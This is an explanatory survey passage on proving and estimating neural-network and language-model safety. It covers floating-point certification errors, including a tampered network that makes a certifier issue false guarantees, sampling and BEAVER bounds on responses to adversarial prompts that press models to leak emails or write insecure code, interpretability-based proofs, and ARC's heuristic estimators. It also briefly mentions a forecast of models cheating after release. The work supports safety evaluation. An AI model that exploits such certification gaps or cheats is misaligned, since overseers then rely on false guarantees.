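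Floating-point rounding seems to pose little danger to guarantees about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the distances researchers normally use. Murray then added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted its effect again at the output. With exact numbers the two almost cancel, but in floating point the rounding errors remain. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 guarantees were now false. After a similar change to another classifier, at least 7.9% were false.

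Murray's method adds a safety margin for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead verifies the program code directly, on examples with up to 170,000 parameters. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that mismatches can also arise from file conversion, because a trained network may pass through several formats before it reaches the verifier and each conversion can change what the network computes.

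The competition had to change its rules for similar reasons. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on the inputs or outputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the inputs had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not be used against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since borderline cases still depend on how that software rounds.

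### What the tools proved

Most instances in 2026 concerned local robustness or a similar property. Many of the rest set simple limits on outputs. For example, a database network must predict a record's position to within a given error, and a power-grid network must not overload a transmission line by more than a given amount.

A few properties concerned the consequences of a network's outputs. For a simulated drone, the tools had to prove facts about whether the controller keeps it stable, which requires a description of how the drone moves. A small network supplied that description, and the whole problem had six inputs. Another benchmark had nine control tasks, each with two to six variables.

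The sentence classifier comes closest to an AI adviser. One version sorts queries for a medical chatbot into two classes. Its designers took a sentence, generated rewordings and used a separate language model to turn each one into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the results, and the verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. It succeeded for 418 of the 1,080 boxes across both versions of the classifier. The other 662 each contained a point with the wrong label, although that point may not correspond to any real sentence. A rewording the designers did not think of could also fall outside the box. For the patient on a blood thinner, such a proof could show only that certain rewordings of the question get the same label, and would not cover the answer an adviser then writes.

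## Proven bounds on what a language model will say

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN analyze a single run of a network, from input to output. A language model runs once for every token it generates and usually samples that token, so its output for a given prompt is a probability distribution over responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^32, or 10^160, possible 32-token responses.

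Softmax turns the network's final outputs into token probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. Unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, any response can occur, including a harmful one, so no one can prove that the model never responds harmfully. The useful question is how often it does. To answer it, researchers use a judge, a fixed procedure that labels a response acceptable or harmful.

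*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why the older methods don't carry over to language models. The bounds those methods produce become far too loose on networks of this size, and outsiders cannot see the parameters of proprietary models.

### What sampling can establish

A tester can draw many responses and count the violations. If a model breaks some rule with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all comply is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 0.003 and n is 1,000. So if 1,000 samples contain no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.003. In general, when n samples contain no violation, the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality because no patient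 in their series had died.

By the same rule, showing that violations are rarer than one in a million takes about three million samples with no violations. Even that rate may be too high, because at a million queries a day it allows an average of one harmful response a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

A small sample of responses can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

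Importance sampling finds rare responses sooner. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to harmful responses, then corrects for the alteration. A harmful response that the altered copy is 100 times as likely to produce as the original counts as one hundredth of a violation. With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples. The estimated violation rate is right on average, but it can be too low if the altered copy rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original produces.

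Another approach is to extrapolate from a small set of test prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, then extended the trend among the worst prompts to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't guarantee that the risk is below a given level.

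All these figures hold only for the kind of prompts the tester sampled. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts for the same model in two ways. The median response was 592 tokens long with one method and 20,003 tokens, the maximum allowed, with the other.

Real conversations are a better guide to deployment, though still an imperfect one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took the opening parts of users' conversations and had a new model write the next response. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations and set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. Most of their forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But for one kind of cheating they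 forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system.

### BEAVER's tree of responses

Sampling also wastes information. Each run of the model computes the probability of every possible next token, but the sampler keeps only the token it draws. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses the other probabilities too, and computes bounds that hold with certainty for a given prompt.

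BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses that starts from the empty response. At each step, it runs the model once on one partial response and adds the possible next tokens as branches. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a response reaches its end marker or the maximum length, the judge labels it.

Suppose the responses that the judge has accepted so far have a total probability of 0.6, those it has rejected have 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response is then at least 0.6, if everything unresolved turns out to be harmful, and at most 0.9, if it all turns out to be acceptable.

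Extending a partial response leaves the bounds unchanged, because it only divides that response's probability among its continuations. Labelling a complete response either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. The bounds are therefore valid after every step and can only move closer together. BEAVER is again using branch and bound, but without over-approximating the network. It runs the model itself, so each run takes more compute with a larger model, but the model's size does not in itself loosen the bounds.

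Suresh and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that writes computer commands. The prompt is a request for a list of all the files in a folder. The judge rejects any command that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the name of a sensitive system file. In the first run, "ls" (which lists files) has a probability of 0.60, "echo" has 0.15 and "rm" has 0.12. The other options share the remaining 0.13.

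BEAVER extends "ls" first because it is the most probable. The second run gives a probability of 0.36 that the response continues to "ls -la" and 0.18 that it ends after "ls". The third run extends "ls -la" and gives a probability of 0.30 that the response ends there. The judge accepts both complete commands, which raises the lower bound to 0.48. BEAVER continues until no unresolved response has a probability above 0.08, a limit called the tolerance. By then it has used eight runs and found another harmless command with probability 0.10 and a destructive one with probability 0.09, so the final bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. The unresolved responses still add up to 0.33, although each is below the tolerance.

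For some rules, the judge can reject a response before it is complete. A command that contains "rm" breaks the rule whatever comes next, so BEAVER can drop that whole branch. In the toy example, rejecting "rm" and "chmod" immediately avoids three of the eight runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. The judge can't accept a response early, because one that starts harmlessly can still break the rule later. This tends to make it harder to prove that a prompt is safe than that it is risky.

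The shortcut also requires that nothing later in the response can undo the violation, which is often not true of advice. "Stop taking the tablets" is dangerous advice for some patients, but the sentence might continue "only if your doctor tells you to". A judge would usually need to see the whole response before deciding whether its advice is harmful.

Suresh and colleagues prove that extending the most probable partial response first reaches any given tolerance in as few runs as any method that starts from an empty tree and extends one partial response per run. The proof relies on the fact that a partial response is never more probable than its own beginning. Every method must extend all the partial responses whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends exactly those. The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest bounds or the quickest verdict for a given number of runs.

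The tolerance also limits the total work. The probabilities of all partial responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed a tolerance of 0.001. For responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, far fewer than 10^160.

To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step. It counts the probability of the rest as unresolved, so its bounds remain valid. An earlier tool, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), also considers only the most probable tokens, but its results describe a text generator restricted to those tokens.

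### Results on five models

Suresh and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. All the prompts included instructions that pressed the model to misbehave.

In the privacy task, the prompt listed five people's names and email addresses, and the model had to supply a sixth person's address. The judge rejected any response that contained one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the coding task, the model continued a program that stopped just before an insecure line, and the judge checked for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model continued a text, and the judge was a learned classifier called Detoxify. Responses could be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

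A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9, safe if it proved the probability was above 0.9, and open if it proved neither. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Parameters | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
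| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The label "safe" is lenient, since a model can still break the rule almost one time in ten on a prompt with that label. These certificates are much weaker than a guarantee of at most one violation in a million.

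The number of open prompts depends on how widely a model spreads its probability. An email address is short, and the models usually put most of the probability on a few addresses, so BEAVER needed an average of 19 runs per prompt and left 6% of the prompts open. Code can continue in many more ways, so BEAVER needed an average of 1,139 runs per prompt in that task and left 46% open.

Checking a prompt took 3.5 seconds on average for privacy, 133 seconds for code and 123 seconds for toxicity. Because BEAVER can check 32 prompts at once, it finished each set of 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. In the toxicity task, the judge took up 73% of the time.

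Lowering the tolerance settles more prompts but requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

The results also depend on how the software picks tokens. Those in the table are for the model's raw probabilities, but deployed systems often favour the more likely tokens. With one typical setting, the number of open coding prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9. A developer can verify the deployed setting directly, with less computation, but a certificate for one setting doesn't cover another.

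The certificates also assume that the model's probabilities stay the same from run to run. When Suresh and colleagues repeated a test, the reported probabilities varied slightly, enough to change between three and six of 300 verdicts. Rounding in parallel arithmetic is a likely cause.

### How much better than sampling?

Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampler that draws complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it finds. The sampler's bounds are also certain, but every draw requires generating a full response, and repeated responses add nothing to the total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampler did, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many with about two thirds of the runs. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampler needed 13 times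 as many runs.

The toxicity result makes sampling look worse than it is. An ordinary statistical test only has to count violations, and the sampler's limit of 2,500 runs is enough to generate 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 55 of those are toxic, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is well above one half, which is more than enough to call the prompt risky. Gemma's responses were toxic at least 68% of the time on average, so for many of its prompts, BEAVER's real advantage over a simple count is that it gives proof rather than high confidence.

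### From one prompt to many

Each BEAVER certificate covers only one exact prompt. This is a serious limitation, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

To make a claim about many prompts, a tester defines a collection of them and draws a random sample. For the coding task, Suresh and colleagues paired each of 32 unfinished programs with 128 sets of instructions, which gave 4,096 prompts, and drew 300. BEAVER certified 155 of these as risky for Llama-3.3-70B. Suresh and colleagues then applied the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a range for the whole collection from a count in a sample, and found with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in the collection are risky for that model.

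Each verdict on a sampled prompt is proved, but the step from 300 prompts to the whole collection is statistical. The interval also gives only a minimum for the share of risky prompts. The true share could be higher than the interval's upper end of 57%, because 120 of the 300 prompts were undecided and some of those may be risky. Counting the safe prompts instead would give a valid minimum for the share of safe ones.

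The statistical step was avoidable in this case, because BEAVER could check all 4,096 prompts in about five hours at the average speed in the experiments. Nobody can check every question that real users will ask, because no complete list of them exists.

Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for defining such collections and drawing independent samples from them, as the interval requires. For most of their certificates, they tested one response to each sampled prompt. For example, they concluded that a model that reads images gave wrong or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time when asked about right turns in the rain. They also combined Lumos with an earlier version of BEAVER and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under hostile prompts. These percentages depend on how the researchers built the collection, so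 a developer can lower the measured risk by adding harmless prompts, without changing the model.

### Proving only that harm is possible

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. Its method searches the same kind of tree for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

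The search uses the difference between the network's average internal activity on 64 harmful responses and its average on 64 harmless ones. It favours partial responses that are fairly probable and whose internal activity points in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. As with alpha-beta-CROWN, a poor search cannot make the bound wrong.

The tests covered three open models' responses to requests for dangerous or illegal help, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. Ordinary sampling usually found no harmful response, so its lower bound on the probability of harm was zero. The new method usually proved a lower bound above zero, between about 10^−39 and 10^−6. Sampling gave a much stronger bound where harmful responses were common. In one test, 8.6% of the samples were harmful, which gave a statistical lower bound of 2.4%, while the proved bound was about 4 × 10^−9.

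A lower bound of 10^−39 has little practical meaning, since softmax already implies that almost any response is possible. The harmful responses that the search finds are more useful, because developers can train the model to avoid them. But the method never gives an upper bound on harm, so it can't show that a prompt is safe.

Suresh and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it on 50 coding prompts and 50 toxicity prompts, with roughly the same budget as BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 13 coding prompts and 20 toxicity prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 18 and 47.

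### Longer answers

The amount of computation BEAVER needs depends on how many partial responses have a probability above the tolerance, and this number grows with the length of the response and the variety of possible wordings. Lowering the tolerance helps little with long answers. If the most probable token always has a probability of 0.8, no 32-token response can have a probability above 0.8^32, or about 0.0008, which is already below the tolerance of 0.001 that BEAVER used for code and toxicity. For 200 tokens, the limit is about 4 × 10^−20. BEAVER could still prove that a prompt is risky if the violations come early, but it could not check enough complete answers to prove that the prompt is safe.

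This problem also affects well-behaved models. A model can refuse a request in thousands of ways, each with a small probability, so a prompt can remain unresolved even if the model almost always refuses. The length limit in the experiments hides part of the problem, because the judge treats a response as complete at 32 tokens and doesn't evaluate what the model would have written next.

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and BEAVER cannot enumerate all the possible chains. Suresh and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each prompt and computed bounds on the answer after each one. With one reasoning model, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so proving a bound for one chain establishes little about the prompt as a whole.

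BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can compute them for an open model, but outside testers usually can't get them for a proprietary one.

### What the judge decides

Suresh and colleagues prove bounds on how often a given judge will accept a response. They treat the judge as a black box and acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover responses that a learned judge such as Detoxify misclassifies. The bounds do not show whether the judge's verdicts are a good measure of harm.

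A small change to the judge can alter the result. Detoxify gives each text a score, and the researchers chose 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both counts are correct for their thresholds, and the proofs provide no basis for choosing between them.

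Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words as judges. For the patient on a blood thinner, such a judge might reject any answer containing "stop taking". It would then reject "do not stop taking your tablets before you speak to your dentist" and accept "skip your tablets for a week".

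## Shorter proofs from understanding a network's inner workings

Turing's proof about a factorial program covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines because it uses the assertion u = r!, a fact about how the program works. Without such a fact, a proof has to go through cases, and a large network has far too many.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such facts by studying a trained network's parameters to work out what procedure the network follows. A correct explanation should make proofs about the network shorter, so researchers can also use proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on the standards of the field, describes a test in which researchers turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy, then look at how tight the guarantee is and how much computation it takes.

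### The largest of four numbers

In the founding experiment, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on the very simple task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

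The researchers took one network apart and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention layer gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 10, 50, 49, 20, about 77% of the weight falls on 50 and almost all the rest on 49, so the answer is 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 10,000 has a maximum that small.

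Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible sequences, which is a much broader claim than local robustness. The first part of each proof is a general argument that a certain calculation on the parameters never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second part records that calculation for a particular network. A wrong explanation of how the network works therefore lowers the minimum accuracy they can prove, but the proof remains valid.

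They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and tried 102 strategies. The table shows four of them.

| What the proof goes through | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with a correction for shared effects | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
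| Pairs of numbers, without the correction | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so two different distracting numbers together can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse one could alone. To show that the network handles 50, 30, 40, 20, it is enough to check the sequences made from 50, 20 and 30 and those made from 50, 20 and 40. The last number is always included because the network computes its answer at that position. This strategy cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

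Going down to pairs means bounding some effects separately and assuming the worst for each, which loosens the overall bound, as in interval propagation. Suppose one term is y and another is z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The first term is at least 0 and the second at least −10.1, so the separate bounds allow a sum as low as −10.1. The sum is actually z, so its true minimum is −0.1. The correction moves the average effect of y from the second term to the first, where it cancels, and leaves only z to bound separately. This works well when an explanation shows which quantities matter and which barely vary.

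Better explanations also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues found that the same kind of short proof tended to establish a higher accuracy for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern closely than for networks whose attention followed it less closely.

### Structureless noise

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices of parameters. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The rest is small and looks like noise. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying, but would then have to assume that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee too weak to be useful.

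Suppose a hundred parts of a network each add an error of 0.01, either up or down. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1, and the gap between this bound and the typical total can widen with every layer.

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If they are right, better interpretability will not solve the problem, because there is nothing left to explain. The work also has other limitations. The networks had no ReLU layers, the researchers found no way to bound the copying step without heavy computation, and the proofs taught them nothing substantially new about the networks.

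### From 8,300 parameters to 33 million

Later work has kept to small networks or parts of larger ones. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of these networks gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. The 2026 paper identifies the main bottleneck as having to write a new proof by hand for every model and task.

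The paper's proposed remedy is a crosscoder, a second network trained to redescribe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In principle, one recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The recipe follows the gap between the real activity and the redescription from layer to layer:

gap after a layer ≤ K × (gap before it) + (new error from the layer),

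where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the gap can reach 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after four layers. Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit at once, and ReLU applied to a sum differs from the sum of separate ReLUs.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were too loose to be useful for the whole model, but they were informative within a single ReLU layer. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 63%. This reduces one source of error, but the useful bounds for complete networks still come from toy models.

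Other researchers certify narrower claims about a network's workings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as which parts of the input receive the most weight, that hold for every small change to a given input. *BlockCert* (2025) gives numerical guarantees for mechanisms extracted from a transformer one block at a time.

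### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for the typical case instead of the worst one. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their experiment, was already working on this. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the common mathematical habit of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate. They call this reasoning a heuristic argument.

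For example, 7.85% of the whole numbers up to a million are prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for a share of 0.0785², or about 6,160 pairs. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than the 1/4 that independence implies, which doubles the estimate to about 12,320. Similarly, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3 rather than 4/9, which lowers the estimate by a quarter to about 9,240. Making the same correction for 5, 7 and every larger prime brings the estimate to about 8,140, close to the true count of 8,169.

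The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, which can't happen with proved bounds like BEAVER's. A heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction, and a new argument can always overturn it. The main problem, which Christiano and colleagues pose as open, is to find a general procedure that accepts intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how such estimates might apply to a dangerous AI system. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would need about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. Now suppose the first two conditions respond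 to the same feature of the input, so that the second holds in a tenth of the cases where the first does. The probability is then 10^−13, which is 100,000 times higher. If nobody points out the shared feature, the estimate will be far too low, and the calculation will contain no sign of the error.

The Center calls its estimates mechanistic, meaning that they are derived from the network's structure without assuming that the network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. It has no formal definition of the word but gives an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, and the only available argument supports an average of 0. A sampler estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the hundred known cases and assumes an average of 0 for the rest, so its estimate stays close to 0 until someone explains the pattern. This approach is meant to avoid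 trusting a model that behaves well only on the inputs that testers happen to try, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

The explanation supplied to the estimator could be as large and unreadable as the network, and the Center doesn't require the estimator to check it. A false explanation could therefore produce a false estimate, so the Center relies on the process that generates explanations being accurate on average. With a certificate, by contrast, an unreliable person or program can find the proof because a reliable checker examines it.

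### Tests on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested early versions of these ideas on small transformers. The methods estimated how often a model would rank an unlikely token first when its inputs came from an exactly defined source, such as a generator of English text or computer code. One group of methods, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and uses it to estimate the chance of an extreme value. The other group uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token.

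Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. The best importance sampler had an average error of 2.2 on one model and 3.2 on another, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 and 6.9 for always giving the same estimate. For each of the eight kinds of input on both models, the better of the two importance samplers had the lowest error.

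*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to err the other way, because extreme values inside language models are more common than the fitted distributions suggest. The paper proposes a third approach, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. An event with probability one in a million might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before.

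### Random networks and a public contest

In 2025 the Center set itself a more precise goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that, given a short enough explanation of the network, is on average at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The Center expects an estimator that only matches sampling in general to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

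The main result so far applies to untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of ReLU networks with random parameters when the inputs follow a bell curve. The method starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network. For example, if a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method also tracks how units vary together, in pairs and in larger groups. With more computation, it can track larger groups.

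On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling N times is useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N, but with similar computation the new method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. The Center also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked no better than ordinary training.

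These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware. A public contest soon confirmed that the method also scales badly with depth.

The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to estimate the average activity of random networks within a fixed computing budget. In the first phase, which ended in the summer of 2026, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run a network on roughly 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

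A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the Center's method for tracking groups of up to three units beat sampling 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. Tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. One of the better published entries, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* by skye_nygaard (2026), still ran the network on many inputs but spread them evenly instead of choosing them at random. Its mean squared error was 2.4 × 10^−7, compared with 6.5 × 10^−7 for ordinary sampling. The leading teams had much lower errors but had not published their methods.

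### Will these methods scale?

Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, argues for optimism in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He says that when a calculation in mathematics or physics gives a surprising result, people almost always find an explanation eventually. He thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, which he regards as more complex than other computations but not different in kind. He also suggests that explaining a behaviour may not be much harder than finding it, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. He puts the chance of this at less than 50–50, and the chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

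He also concedes that the Center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Random networks are a favourable case because their parameters are independent. Training creates particular dependencies among large groups of units, and the current method leaves these out. The contest results are a further reason for doubt, because depth caused trouble even in untrained networks. So far, the method has been shown to have an advantage over sampling on wide, shallow, random networks, but not on a language model.

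Some critics think the programme is too ambitious. One commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier account of the programme, liked the ideas but wanted the Center to improve and test the assumptions behind statistical analyses of networks, and to stop treating its approach as the foundation for a universal theory. The Center replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

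Another objection, from a commenter on Christiano's essay, is that whether an action serves a person's purposes depends on what the person meant, the circumstances and the effects on others, and much of this is not in the network. As with BEAVER's judge, somebody would still have to build the right detector. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center agrees that choosing what to aim for is the most neglected part of the programme.

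The same essay describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's parameters could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It does not yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial case.

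## What the impossibility theorems establish

Several recent papers use old theorems about computer programs to argue that there can be no general way to prove an AI system safe, however good the tools become. Nobody disputes the theorems, but some of the papers draw conclusions about AI that don't follow from them.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly every time. Suppose that a program H could. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist. Mathematicians call a problem of this kind undecidable.

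A perfect safety checker is impossible for the same reason. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever print "take a double dose". We could then find out whether a program P stops by writing a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then prints "take a double dose". The new program prints that sentence if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

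Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for almost any property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. The property must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs must have it while others lack it. "Never prints anything harmful" meets both conditions under any sensible definition of harm.

Both theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program, but people can still settle particular cases. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n with n above 2. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s established that this program never stops. Software engineers have also built many sound checkers that test whether programs stop and sometimes return "unknown". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on the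 same task. The models often predicted correctly whether a program would stop, but for programs that would not stop, they frequently failed to produce a proof that a checker would accept.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Turing's theorem and related results that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave unpredictably. But a system can contain unpredictable parts and still have provable properties. The seL4 kernel runs arbitrary programs, and no algorithm can predict what all of them will do, but the proofs about the kernel hold whatever the programs do.

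### Certifying a system for every possible input

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned if it has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. The paper treats a system as a function with parameters, and alignment as any mathematically defined score between 0 and 1. A system is aligned if its score is close enough to 1. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, but accepts that a verifier can have any two of these qualities. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

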